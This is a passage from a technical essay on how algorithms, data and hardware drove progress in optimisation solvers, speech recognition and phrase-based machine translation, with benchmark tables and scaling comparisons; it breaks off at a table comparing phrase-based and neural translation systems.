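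In January 2008, no solver could handle one linear program with 29 million variables. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and about ten years later modern software on an 88-core machine solved it in 16.5 hours. By then, both more hardware and better software were contributing to the speedup.

Improvements in algorithms and hardware had also begun to work against each other. Better algorithms are designed to reduce the number of branches, while additional cores help mainly by exploring more branches at once. The old solvers finished two of the 339 MILPs without branching, and the new ones finished 25 that way. Extra cores can be useless on such problems. Among the 13 problems that took the new solvers more than half an hour, a single-core run was fastest on four.

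### How to get almost any speed-up

The factor of 50 leaves out the MILPs that only the new solvers could finish. Including them means choosing a time for the old solvers' failures, and this choice largely determines the answer. Koch and colleagues calculated the apparent speed-up on the 2017 problems under several rules:

| Time limit | Time counted for an unsolved problem | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
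| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 226 |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1,647 |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 8,125 |

The choice of problems matters just as much. At a 2018 conference, Gurobi claimed its solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, based on 99 of MIPLIB's 240 problems. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) recounts that the company apologised on the last day of the conference. The owners of CPLEX and Xpress then asked Hans Mittelmann, who runs the main public benchmarks, to remove their results.

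Koch and colleagues acknowledge that vendors had tuned their newer solvers on MIPLIB, which probably exaggerates progress. On the other hand, people rarely submit models that no current solver can handle, so the collection misses some kinds of problem. Timo Berthold, a co-author, works for Fair Isaac, which sells Xpress and benefits if solvers appear to have improved a lot. However, the study doesn't rank the vendors, and its finding that every old solver failed on 149 problems doesn't depend on the method of averaging solution times.

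### LP on graphics processors

As far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs) in 2020. GPUs are bad at the irregular matrix calculations that the simplex and barrier methods depend on. First-order methods avoid most of these calculations. They keep a candidate solution and a penalty for each constraint. At each step they raise the penalty on any constraint that the solution violates and adjust the solution to suit the new penalties. This mostly involves multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, which a GPU can spread over thousands of cores.

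In Mittelmann's LP benchmark, which he included when he extended his talk in March 2026, GPU solvers had drawn level with the best conventional one:

| Solver | Processor | Average time | Solved of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | desktop processor | 25.3 seconds | 65 |
| COPT, GPU version | NVIDIA H100 | 21.2 seconds | 64 |
| cuOpt | NVIDIA H100 | 22.4 seconds | 62 |
| PDLP (first-order) | desktop processor | 421 seconds | 50 |

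The comparison slightly favors the GPUs. Mittelmann's *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* sets a time limit of 15,000 seconds for the desktop processor but 1,000 for the GPU, so a failure on the GPU probably raises the average less. An H100 is also far more expensive than a desktop processor. GPU solvers typically solve only to within about one part in ten thousand, according to Huang, Xiao and colleagues' *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026).

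GPU solvers have their main advantage on very large problems. One of them, HPR-LP, took about 41 minutes to solve an LP with 250 million variables on a newer chip, the B200. The first-order methods these solvers use were designed by people, just as the simplex method was. They were slow on ordinary processors, as PDLP's result shows, and became competitive when programmers rewrote them for GPUs. The progress therefore came largely from hardware and human engineering together.

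### GPUs and learned components in MILP

MILP has benefited less, because different branches need different calculations and GPUs work best when every core does the same thing. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026) gives each solver ten minutes on each of 233 MIPLIB problems. The company, which sells modelling software, can't publish individual scores for commercial solvers, so it combines the results of COPT, CPLEX and Xpress. These are the results from October 2026:

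| Solver | Found a solution | Proved it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| cuOpt, small desktop GPU | 232 | 86 |
| cuOpt, B200 | 231 | 85 |
| HiGHS, open source, no GPU | 217 | 128 |
| Worst of three commercial solvers on each problem | 221 | 144 |
| Best of three commercial solvers on each problem | 232 | 212 |

cuOpt is very good at finding solutions quickly. GAMS scores each solver by how far its best solution is from the optimum, averaged over the ten minutes, with lower scores better. cuOpt scored 0.0088, against 0.0122 for the average of the commercial solvers. But it proved far fewer solutions optimal, and a much more powerful GPU made no difference to that number. The B200 machine had a slower conventional processor, which may have held it back. Better software helped more. Earlier in 2026, a new version of cuOpt cut its score on an unchanged GPU from 0.0887 to 0.0426.

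Learned components haven't replaced the engineered core of these solvers either. Huang and colleagues report that some developers have added machine learning, and that Alibaba's MindOpt includes a tool that automatically tunes a solver's settings, but that most modern MILP solvers still rely on branch-and-bound. A neural network could suggest a good plan for the paint factory, but the solver would still need bounds like those above to prove that no better plan exists.

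In October 2025, Huawei's OptVerse, which Mittelmann calls "the AI code", narrowly led his MIPLIB benchmark. It averaged 117 seconds to COPT's 133, and each solved 218 problems. Mittelmann then randomly reordered the variables and constraints again, which does not change the problems mathematically. On the new ordering, COPT averaged 101 seconds and solved 219 problems, while OptVerse averaged 173 seconds and solved 210. OptVerse may have been tuned too closely to the earlier ordering, but the versions may also have differed between the two tests.

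Benchmarks can no longer easily settle such questions. Gurobi withdrew from Mittelmann's tests in August 2024. One reason it gave was that the benchmark's administrators lack the time and resources to detect over-tuned solvers, especially now that developers tune them with machine learning.

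## Speech recognition with Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models

Chess engines and solvers use faster computers mainly to search further. A speech recogniser also searches, but its accuracy depends heavily on how much recorded speech it was trained on. Speech recognition can therefore show whether a system with a hand-designed structure keeps improving with more training data.

### From sound to words

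The standard recogniser of the 1990s and 2000s was the GMM-HMM, which models individual sounds with Gaussian mixtures and their order with a hidden Markov model. It cuts a recording into about a hundred short frames a second and describes each frame by a few dozen numbers, called features. Engineers designed the features to keep what distinguishes one speech sound from another and discard the rest. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by four research groups, describes a typical system that took 13 numbers from the frequency spectrum of each frame, added their rates of change and compressed the result to 39 numbers.

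A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word, such as K, AE and T for "cat". The recogniser splits each sound into a beginning, a middle and an end, called states. Neighbouring sounds affect pronunciation, so the AE in "cat" can have different states from the AE in "man". With 45 basic sounds, there are over 90,000 combinations of a sound and its two neighbours. Most combinations are too rare to model separately, so a program merges similar states until a few thousand remain.

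Each state has a Gaussian mixture, which gives the probability of a frame x in state s:

p(x | s) = Σₘ cₘ · N(x; μₘ, Σₘ)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μₘ and spread Σₘ, and the weights cₘ add up to 1. For example, if men and women pronounce a vowel with different frequencies, a separate Gaussian can cover each group. The hidden Markov model adds the probabilities of staying in a state and of moving to the next, so it can still match a slowly spoken "cat".

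The recogniser then searches for the words that best explain the sound, weighted by how likely those words are in the first place. An n-gram language model estimates that likelihood from counts of short word sequences. Testers measure the result by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

### Where extra data and computing could go

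The simplest way to use more training speech was to add Gaussians. In the IBM system described in *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006), the number of Gaussians for each state was proportional to N^0.2, where N is the number of training frames for that state. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 15% more Gaussians per state, though engineers could also raise the constant of proportionality or divide the sounds into more states. IBM's largest model had 21,500 states and 849,000 Gaussians. It took account of three neighbouring sounds on each side, and using three instead of two lowered IBM's error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

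Better training also used more computing. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training fits each state's Gaussians to the sounds that belong to it. Discriminative training then adjusts them so that the correct transcript scores higher than wrong ones that sound similar. This requires running the recogniser over all the training speech, and one round on 2,000 hours took IBM more than 80 processor-days. Woodland and Povey used 265 hours in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* (2000), as far as they knew the largest such experiment at the time. In 2004 IBM used 2,100 hours, and two forms of discriminative training together cut one system's error rate from 22.1% to 19.2%.

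A recogniser can also transcribe a speaker once, use the rough transcript to adapt its models to that voice, and transcribe the speech again. IBM's most accurate 2004 system made several passes with different models. On a 2004 test of telephone conversations, its error rate was 26.7% after the first pass, 18.8% after the second and 16.4% after the third. A larger language model and a final comparison of alternative transcripts reduced it to 15.2%.

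That system could take ten times as long as the recording. A version that ran in real time had an error rate of 19.0%, so ten times the computing removed a fifth of the errors, or about 6% per doubling. Some of that gain came from the slower system's additional models. Further computing reduced errors much less. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *CUED HTK Large Vocabulary Recognition Systems*, a 2003 Cambridge recogniser that ran in less than ten times real time had an error rate only 5–7% higher, in relative terms, than a version that took 190 times real time. Each doubling of computing therefore removed less than 2% of the errors.

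### How much speech would be enough?

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used published results to estimate how much speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. Lamel and co-authors had trained broadcast news recognisers on different amounts of transcribed speech:

| Hours of speech | Word error rate | Points gained per doubling |
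|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | – |
| 1 | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 |

Moore described the error rate as falling in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the training hours. On these data, it would approach zero at 600,000 to 800,000 hours, and on another set of Lamel's results, at 3 to 10 million hours. Moore roughly estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still have an error rate of 10–20%.

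The upper estimate for the first dataset can be reproduced from the last three rows of the table, which show an average gain of 1.4 points per doubling. At that rate, removing the remaining 18 points would take nearly 13 doublings, or about 800,000 hours. But the gains shrink throughout the table, so the trend was already flattening. If each doubling instead kept removing 7% of the remaining errors, as it did on average over the same rows, it would take about 31 doublings to cut errors tenfold, which is roughly the gap Moore reports between machines and people.

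Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough, so the field needed a method that would change the slope. The extrapolation depends on engineers keeping the same model and training method as the data grows, but they soon changed both.

### From 400 to 2,200 hours

DARPA's EARS programme paid volunteers to talk to each other by telephone about set topics, producing about 2,000 hours of new training speech called the Fisher data. *Experiments with Fisher Data* (Evermann, Jia and colleagues, 2004) trained Cambridge's recogniser on increasing amounts of it. A later paper from the same group, *Training LVCSR Systems on Thousands of Hours of Data* (Evermann, Chan and colleagues, 2005), covered 360 to 2,200 hours. *Progress in English Conversational Telephone Speech Transcription* (Sim, Gales and colleagues, 2005) then increased the number of Gaussians.

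All these error rates are for the 2003 test set from NIST, the US standards institute, with a single pass and no adaptation to the speaker:

| Hours of speech | Gaussians | Maximum-likelihood training | With discriminative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 170,000 | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| 800 | 170,000 | 30.5% | 25.1% |
| 2,200 | 170,000 | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| 2,200 | 320,000 | 29.0% | 23.3% |
| 2,200 | 540,000 | 28.3% | 23.1% |

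With a fixed model, each doubling of the training data lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 0.8 points under discriminative training, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points under maximum-likelihood training. The maximum-likelihood results alone could reasonably have been read as a plateau. The advantage of discriminative training grew from 4.9 points at 400 hours of data to 6.0 points at 2,200 hours.

Adding Gaussians also helped. With discriminative training, going from the smallest model trained on 800 hours to the largest trained on 2,200 hours gained 2.0 points, or 1.4 points per doubling of data. The per-doubling figure overstates the effect of data if a larger model would also have helped at 800 hours. The final increase in model size helped little, and Sim and colleagues found that discriminative training helped larger models less than smaller ones.

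The kind of speech also affected accuracy. Replacing 360 hours of older recordings with 400 hours of Fisher data lowered the maximum-likelihood error rate from 31.7% to 30.8%, three times the gain from doubling the Fisher data to 800 hours.

IBM's results are similar. Increasing the training data from 360 to 2,100 hours cut its error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, or 1.7 points per doubling. Chen and colleagues attributed about half of this to a better language model trained on the new transcripts, which leaves about 0.8 points per doubling for the sound model.

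### The neural networks of 2012

The neural recognisers in Hinton and colleagues' review replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network but kept the hidden Markov model, the dictionary and the language model. A GMM-HMM also labelled each frame of the training data with its state. In the experiment on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the network had seven hidden layers and took 11 frames at a time as input.

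Three of the groups tested such networks on five large tasks, and Switchboard had two test sets. The figures for Bing give the share of sentences with any error, and the rest are word error rates.

| Task | Training hours | Neural network | GMM-HMM, same data | GMM-HMM, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
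| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

On Switchboard, a GMM-HMM trained on 2,000 hours of speech almost matched the network, which was trained on 309 hours. This doesn't show that using the network was equivalent to having 6.5 times as much data, because the 2,000-hour GMM-HMM had other advantages over the 309-hour GMM-HMM. The 309-hour system made one pass without adapting to the speaker. The 2,000-hour system adapted to each speaker, made several passes, combined competing transcripts and had more than three times as many parameters.

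Cambridge's earlier results help separate these effects because some appear to be from the same 2003 test, the half of NIST's test set that came from Fisher conversations. In a single pass without adaptation, Cambridge's discriminatively trained GMM-HMM had an error rate of 22.7% with 360 hours of training data. Using 2,200 hours and more Gaussians lowered the error rate to 19.5%. That 3.2-point improvement is little more than a third of the 8.8-point gap between the two GMM-HMMs in the 2012 table. Adaptation, extra passes and other engineering probably account for much of the rest.

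The 27.4% baseline also looks weak next to the Cambridge figures. Cambridge had reached 22.7% eight years earlier with only slightly more data, although its recogniser corrected for each speaker's vocal tract length and used a different language model. The network's lead is about four points over the Cambridge result, compared with nine over the baseline. In the 2012 table, the network's lead was also smallest where the GMM-HMMs adapted to the speaker, on broadcast news (7% fewer errors) and YouTube (9%).

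Cambridge's full 2003 recogniser had an error rate of 18.4% on the Fisher half, and its 2004 successor had 14.1%, well below the network's 18.5%. But the network, trained on 309 hours of speech, made only one pass, while the 2003 system needed several to get roughly the same result. Engineers could also add adaptation and further passes to a neural system.

### What held the Gaussian mixtures back

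Not every neural network did better than the Gaussians it replaced. On the 2003 Switchboard test, a network with one hidden layer that took a single frame as input had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the GMM-HMM. Adding the five frames on either side reduced the error rate to 25.7%. A seven-layer network with about the same number of parameters reached 19.6%, and better labels for the training frames accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

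In principle, a mixture with enough Gaussians can approximate any distribution of sounds, but it can need a great many. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points near the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula describes these points with a few parameters, but simple Gaussians can only cover them piece by piece. To save parameters, engineers usually ignored correlations between the numbers in a frame. This works badly when the model uses many neighbouring frames, because those frames resemble each other and so their numbers are correlated.

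The hand-designed features may also have limited accuracy. They compress the spectrum into roughly independent numbers to suit the Gaussians, which may lose some useful information. On TIMIT, a small test of recognising individual sounds, the best networks had an error rate of 20.7% with a less processed spectrum and 22.4% with the standard features.

### Slope or level

To compare the slopes of the two methods, experimenters have to train both kinds of model on at least two amounts of data. An IBM experiment in the 2012 review comes close. It compared an ordinary GMM-HMM with one that used features from a deep network, after both had gone through discriminative training and speaker adaptation:

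| Broadcast news training data | Standard features | Neural features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| 430 hours | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Gain per doubling | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

Here the engineered features improved more between the two rows, and the neural features' lead shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5. But the number of Gaussians tripled, while the network seems to have stayed the same size. The network also had to compress its output to 40 numbers for the Gaussians. A larger network that replaced the Gaussians entirely might have kept its lead.

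The review also reports how a full neural system improved with more data, though without a GMM-HMM for comparison. Doubling the transcribed speech for Bing voice search from 24 to 48 hours cut the sentence error rate from 30.4% to 28.3%, a 7% reduction. Lamel's GMM-HMMs also made 7–8% fewer errors when the data doubled from 33 to 67 hours. The tasks and error measures differ too much for a close comparison, but these results don't suggest that the neural network gained far more from additional data at this scale.

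In 2012, engineers could easily divide GMM training among many machines in a large cluster, but neural network training was hard to split up. They instead used graphics processors, which made network training ten to a hundred times faster. Hinton and colleagues still expected the networks' lead over GMMs to grow, partly because nobody had yet found the best designs or training methods for them.

### NIST's tests and the supposed plateau

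NIST's tests can show whether the best systems had stopped improving before deep networks arrived. Early Switchboard experiments described by ISIP, a speech research group, had error rates of roughly 45–55%. Refinements based on alternative pronunciations or changes in speaking style each lowered the error rate by only about a point. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a new series of tests began in April 2002, with tasks that included broadcast news and telephone speech.

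The most accurate system in the 2003 evaluation had an error rate of 20.4% on telephone conversations. IBM's 2004 system reached 16.1% on the same test, a 21% reduction in one year. Chen and colleagues attributed the improvement about equally to more data and better algorithms. Teams had used the 2003 test during development, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning to it. But IBM also had the lowest error rate in every speed category on the new 2004 tests, and Cambridge's error rate on the Fisher half fell from 18.4% to 14.1%, a 23% reduction.

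Progress on telephone speech had not plateaued by 2004. Gales, Kim and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Progress in the CU-HTK Broadcast News Transcription System* that newly available speech with rough transcripts and better training offered a chance to greatly reduce errors on broadcast news too.

Progress after 2004 is harder to judge. The EARS programme, which had supplied much of the new telephone speech, covered 2002 to 2004. Some speech researchers thought that performance was levelling off below that of human listeners, and that more data would not close the gap. The 2,000-hour GMM-HMM in the 2012 review had an error rate of 18.6% on the Fisher half, compared with 14.1% for Cambridge's 2004 system. The higher error rate more likely reflects how much engineering went into that particular system than a limit of the method, since the earlier system had already done better.

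### After the pipeline

Neural networks were part of the older systems before they replaced Gaussian mixtures. Zhu, Stolcke and colleagues (2005), in *Using MLP Features in SRI's Conversational Speech Recognition System*, added features from small neural networks to a full telephone recogniser. After 2012, networks replaced more of the pipeline, and in systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, a single network converts sound directly into text.

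Error rates then fell quickly. The networks in the 2012 review had an error rate of 16.1% on the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test. Microsoft reached 5.9% on it in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* reports that IBM went from 6.9% to 5.5% in a year.

*Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* puts the human error rate on this test at 5.9% for professional transcribers, while IBM used 5.1%. The best published error rate for recognisers later fell to 4.3%. But most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data, and researchers had tuned their systems on the test itself, so it is no longer much use for judging which recogniser is better.

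Researchers also obtained the enormous amounts of speech that Moore had considered unrealistic. *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (2019) describes training with a million hours of untranscribed speech and only 7,000 hours of transcribed speech. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes a 2025 comparison between Whisper and human listeners. The standard version of Whisper had been trained on more than 75 years of speech (about 660,000 hours), and the version that outperformed people had been trained on more than 500 years (about 4.4 million hours).

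Both totals are close to Moore's estimates for GMM-HMMs, although Moore was extrapolating to almost no errors on broadcast news, an easier kind of audio. The winning version of Whisper was trained on about 29 times as much speech as Moore's 80-year-old had heard. The result was for English, and Eleanor Chodroff, one of the researchers, said that considerable challenges remained in almost all other languages. Nobody has published a GMM-HMM trained on a comparable amount of speech, so the lower end of the GMM-HMM error curve is still an extrapolation.

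## Phrase-based machine translation

Speech recognisers learn mostly from recordings that people have transcribed. A phrase-based translation system also needs human work, in its case sentences paired with their translations, but it can learn from plain text in the language it translates into as well. The web supplied enormous amounts of that text, so engineers could use more computing power without changing the design. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes language models that Google researchers trained on up to two trillion words.

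### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a system has to translate the Spanish sentence *la casa roja es vieja*. Word for word, this is "the house red is old", but the correct translation is "the red house is old".

Training begins with word alignment, which identifies the words that correspond in each pair of translated sentences. The usual method guesses the alignments, uses them to estimate how each word translates, and uses those estimates to make better guesses. If the training set has only two pairs, *la casa* with "the house" and *la puerta* with "the door", the program at first treats "the", "house" and "door" as equally likely translations of *la*. Because "the" appears in both pairs, its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round and to 3/5 after two. "House" then becomes increasingly likely as the translation of *casa*.

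The system next fills a phrase table. A phrase here is any short run of words, even if it isn't a grammatical unit. The system stores a Spanish phrase and an English phrase as a pair if no word in either one aligns with a word outside the pair. *Casa roja* and "red house" qualify, and storing them together also records the change in word order. If *casa roja* occurs 20 times in the training text and aligns with "red house" 16 times, the table gives that translation a probability of 0.8.

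As in speech recognition, an n-gram language model judges how natural the English sounds. With sequences of three words (n = 3), it estimates the chance of each word from the two before it:

P(old | house is) = count(house is old) / count(house is)

Multiplying these probabilities along the sentence gives a probability for the whole of it.

The system combines the phrase table, the language model and a few other measures in a log-linear score:

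score(e) = λ₁ · h₁(e, f) + λ₂ · h₂(e, f) + … + λₖ · hₖ(e, f)

Here f is the Spanish sentence and e is a possible English translation. Each h is a feature, such as the logarithm of the phrase probabilities, the logarithm of the language model's probability, the number of English words, or how far the translation moves phrases from their Spanish order, and each λ is a feature's weight. Suppose the phrase table gives "the house red is old" a probability of 0.4 and "the red house is old" 0.3, while the language model gives them probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten million. With base-10 logarithms and both weights set to 1, the first scores −0.4 − 9 = −9.4 and the second −0.5 − 7 = −7.5, so the system picks the second.

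A phrase-based program translating Spanish into English uses beam search to look for the best-scoring translation. It builds the English from left to right, at each step adding a translation of a Spanish phrase it hasn't yet covered. A five-word sentence has 32 possible sets of covered words and a 30-word sentence has about a billion, even before the program chooses any English words. The program therefore groups partial translations by how many Spanish words they cover, keeps perhaps the best hundred in each group and drops the rest. Sometimes it drops one that would have led to the best translation. A faster computer can keep more candidates and make that mistake less often.

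People designed the division into phrase table and language model, the rule for extracting phrases, the limit on phrase length and the list of features. The phrases, their probabilities and the n-gram counts came from text, so nobody had to write a rule that Spanish adjectives usually follow their nouns. A tuning program set the weights by repeatedly translating a sample of sentences and adjusting them to raise the translation score. The usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many sequences of one to four words the output shares with a human translation.

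### Two trillion words and "stupid backoff"

Many good five-word sequences never occur in a given body of text, however large. The ratio of counts gives them a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole sentence zero. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the most popular remedy at the time, subtracts a small fixed amount from the count of every sequence that does occur and shares the freed probability among sequences that don't. The program has to calculate the shares separately for each context so that the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1.

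Brants and colleagues replaced this with a rule that they named stupid backoff. The score S of a word w after some context is:

- count(context w) / count(context), if the full sequence occurs in the training text
- 0.4 · S(w | the same context without its first word), if it does not

If the program runs out of context, it uses the word's share of all the words in the text.

In lecture slides on language models, Heafield gives the example of "in the Ugrasena" (Ugrasena is a king in Hindu legend). This phrase never occurs in his text, but "Ugrasena" follows about two in every billion uses of "the". Stupid backoff multiplies that rate by 0.4 and gives "Ugrasena" a score of about 0.8 in a billion.

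These scores are not probabilities, because the scores of the words that do occur after "in the" already add up to 1, and any score for "Ugrasena" takes the total above 1. A translation system can still use them because it only has to rank candidate sentences.

The rule's quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training text grew. With more text, the program finds more of the sequences it looks up, so it backs off less often. Careful smoothing also changes the estimates less, because subtracting 0.75 from a count of 3 removes a quarter of it, while subtracting it from a count of 3,000 makes no practical difference.

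The largest models held up to 300 billion n-grams. At eight bytes each, these would fill 2.4 terabytes, far more than a computer in 2007 could hold in memory, so the Google team spread them over many machines. A 2008 patent application by Brants and colleagues explains why the simple rule suited this arrangement. A machine can compute a backoff score directly from relative frequencies, without first normalising probabilities, and the system can store all the counts needed for an n-gram on the same machine. The translation program must consult the model constantly during its search, and the Google system could do this quickly enough to use the full model in a single pass. *Very Large Language Models*, a survey page on statistical translation, mentions the cheaper alternative of keeping the model on disk and reading in parts as needed.

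Google's engineers got more out of their hardware by making the software cruder. Programmers later found more efficient ways to build Kneser-Ney models, using over a hundred billion words on a single machine with a lot of memory. The crude rule was therefore a response to the limits of 2007 computers rather than a permanent limit of n-gram models.

### Does translated text run out of value?

Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008), in *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, measured how translation quality changed with more parallel text. They trained Moses, a widely used open-source phrase-based system, to translate Spanish into English, using up to 1.26 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They drew ten random samples at each of 20 training set sizes and trained a system on each sample, for a total of 200 systems. They scored the output with the NIST metric,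 which is similar to BLEU but gives more weight to rare word sequences.

As Turchi and colleagues added training data, the system's scores rose quickly at first and then slowly. From 5% of the data to 100%, all the scores on their graph lie between 6.8 and 7.6. When they tested the system on sentences from its own training data, where it had already seen every phrase it needed, it scored about 11. They concluded that the phrase-based design could represent much better translations than it was producing, and that the system was limited by what it had learned from text.

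More text of the same kind was not going to close the 3.5-point gap soon. Going from 5% to 100% of the text is 4.3 doublings, so each doubling added less than 0.2 points on average. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 19 more doublings, or roughly half a million times as much text. Turchi and colleagues described a "performance wall" and recommended adding linguistic rules or having the system request translations of particular sentences.

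They also added random noise to the probabilities in the phrase table and language model. Even noise as large as the probabilities lowered the score by at most 10%. The score depended mainly on whether a phrase was in the table at all, which fits Google's experience with crude estimates.

Turchi and colleagues blamed Zipf's law, which says that the r-th most common item in a text occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. A simplified calculation shows how this produces slow growth. Suppose the r-th most common phrase makes up a share c/r of all phrases in use. A training text of N phrases should contain it at least once if r is no greater than cN, so the system learns roughly the cN most common phrases. Their share of new text is

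c · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(cN)) ≈ c · ln(cN) + a constant

Doubling N adds c · ln 2 to the share of new text the system can recognise, however large N already is. If a language had a million phrases in total, c would be about 0.07, and each doubling would add about 5 percentage points. Each further gain of that size needs twice as much additional text as the one before.

*Learning to Translate* (Turchi, 2012) later found this pattern in translation scores, which rose by a constant amount with each doubling of the data across several language pairs and systems. The 2008 paper had reported that its curve seemed to grow even more slowly than a power law. This is compatible with the later result, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any rising power law. The 2008 graph also has a linear horizontal axis, on which a logarithmic curve appears to level off, so a reader could easily mistake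 a steady gain per doubling for a plateau.

Computing power was not the main obstacle to using more parallel text. Training time in the 2008 experiment rose roughly in proportion to the data, and each system trained on a single processor core.

### Phrase-based and neural curves on the same data

The clearest comparison with a learned method comes from Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They had 385.7 million words of English with Spanish translations, and trained systems on 1/1024 of it, 1/512 and so on up to the full amount. They tested each system on news stories. One phrase-based system built its language model only from the Spanish half of its parallel text, while another used a large language model trained on two billion words of Spanish. The neural system had the parallel text alone. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various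 Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, show the graph with the value of every point. These are six of the eleven sizes:

| Parallel text (million words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

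The ordinary phrase-based system improved at every step, by 1.2 BLEU points per doubling on average. Koehn and Knowles say that doubling the training data of such systems gives a fixed gain, but their own curve bends a little. The system gained 1.4 points per doubling over the first five doublings and 1.0 over the last five. (The paper's text puts the final score at 28.4 instead of 28.6, which would make the bend slightly sharper.)

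With the large language model, the gain per doubling fell from 1.2 points in the first half to 0.5 in the second, and the last doubling added only 0.3. That system does look close to levelling off, but only the text for its phrase table was growing. Its language model used two billion words throughout, and doubling both kinds of text would have produced a larger gain.

The neural system started far behind. With the smallest training set, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. It gained 4.2 points per doubling of the training data over the first five doublings and 1.7 over the last five. It overtook the ordinary phrase-based system between 12 and 24 million words, and the phrase-based system with the large language model between 96 and 193 million.

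At the top of the range, however, the two systems trained on parallel text alone were improving at nearly the same rate. The last doubling of the data added 0.8 points to each, so the neural system's lead had nearly stopped growing. By interpolation, the neural system needed about 77 million words to reach the phrase-based system's score of 28.6, a fifth of what the phrase-based system used. To reach the neural system's 31.1, the phrase-based system would have needed about three more doublings at 0.8 points each, or more than three billion words of translated text. Adding a large language model to the phrase-based system closed most of the gap without any more translated text.

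The neural system was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Trained on medical documents and tested on legal ones, it scored 3.9 against 10.2 for the phrase-based system. Given the German for "Look around you", a phrase-based system produced "Schaue by dich around", leaving the unknown words in German, while a neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system also did better on sentences of more than 60 word pieces. The neural system couldn't make much use of extra computing during translation either, because widening its beam helped only up to a point and then made the output worse.

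### The value of plain text

The two phrase-based systems differed only in their language models, so the same curves can be used to estimate how much doubling the language-model text helped. The calculation below assumes that the English and Spanish halves of the parallel text are equally long.

| Parallel text (million words) | Gain from the large language model | Doublings of language-model text | Gain per doubling |
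|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| 386 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A doubling of plain text therefore added between 0.4 and 0.8 BLEU points, less than a doubling of parallel text usually did. The higher figures probably overstate the effect of adding text. The two billion words matched the subject of the test, so part of each gain came from the text's relevance rather than its quantity. This one-off benefit raises the average gain per doubling most when there are few doublings.

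Plain text was still often the better choice, because no one had to translate it. With 3 million words of parallel text, adding the large language model raised the score from 21.2 to 26.2. Without that model, the system needed roughly 50 million words of parallel text to reach the same level.

The language model depended heavily on hardware. The phrase table could grow only as fast as people translated documents, but a company with enough machines could double its language model by crawling more of the web. The application filed by Brants and colleagues mentions a corpus of about a trillion words from public web pages, which Google had contributed to a data library for other researchers.

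### A better-tuned neural system

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, thought the neural curve of 2017 had started so low because of its settings, which suited large training sets but which Koehn and Knowles had also used for small ones. Sennrich and Zhang trained systems to translate TED talks from German into English, starting with the full 3.2 million English words and halving the amount five times, down to 100,000. They gave the phrase-based system no additional language-model text.

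| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| Neural, settings close to those of 2017 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Neural, tuned for small data | 16.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 |

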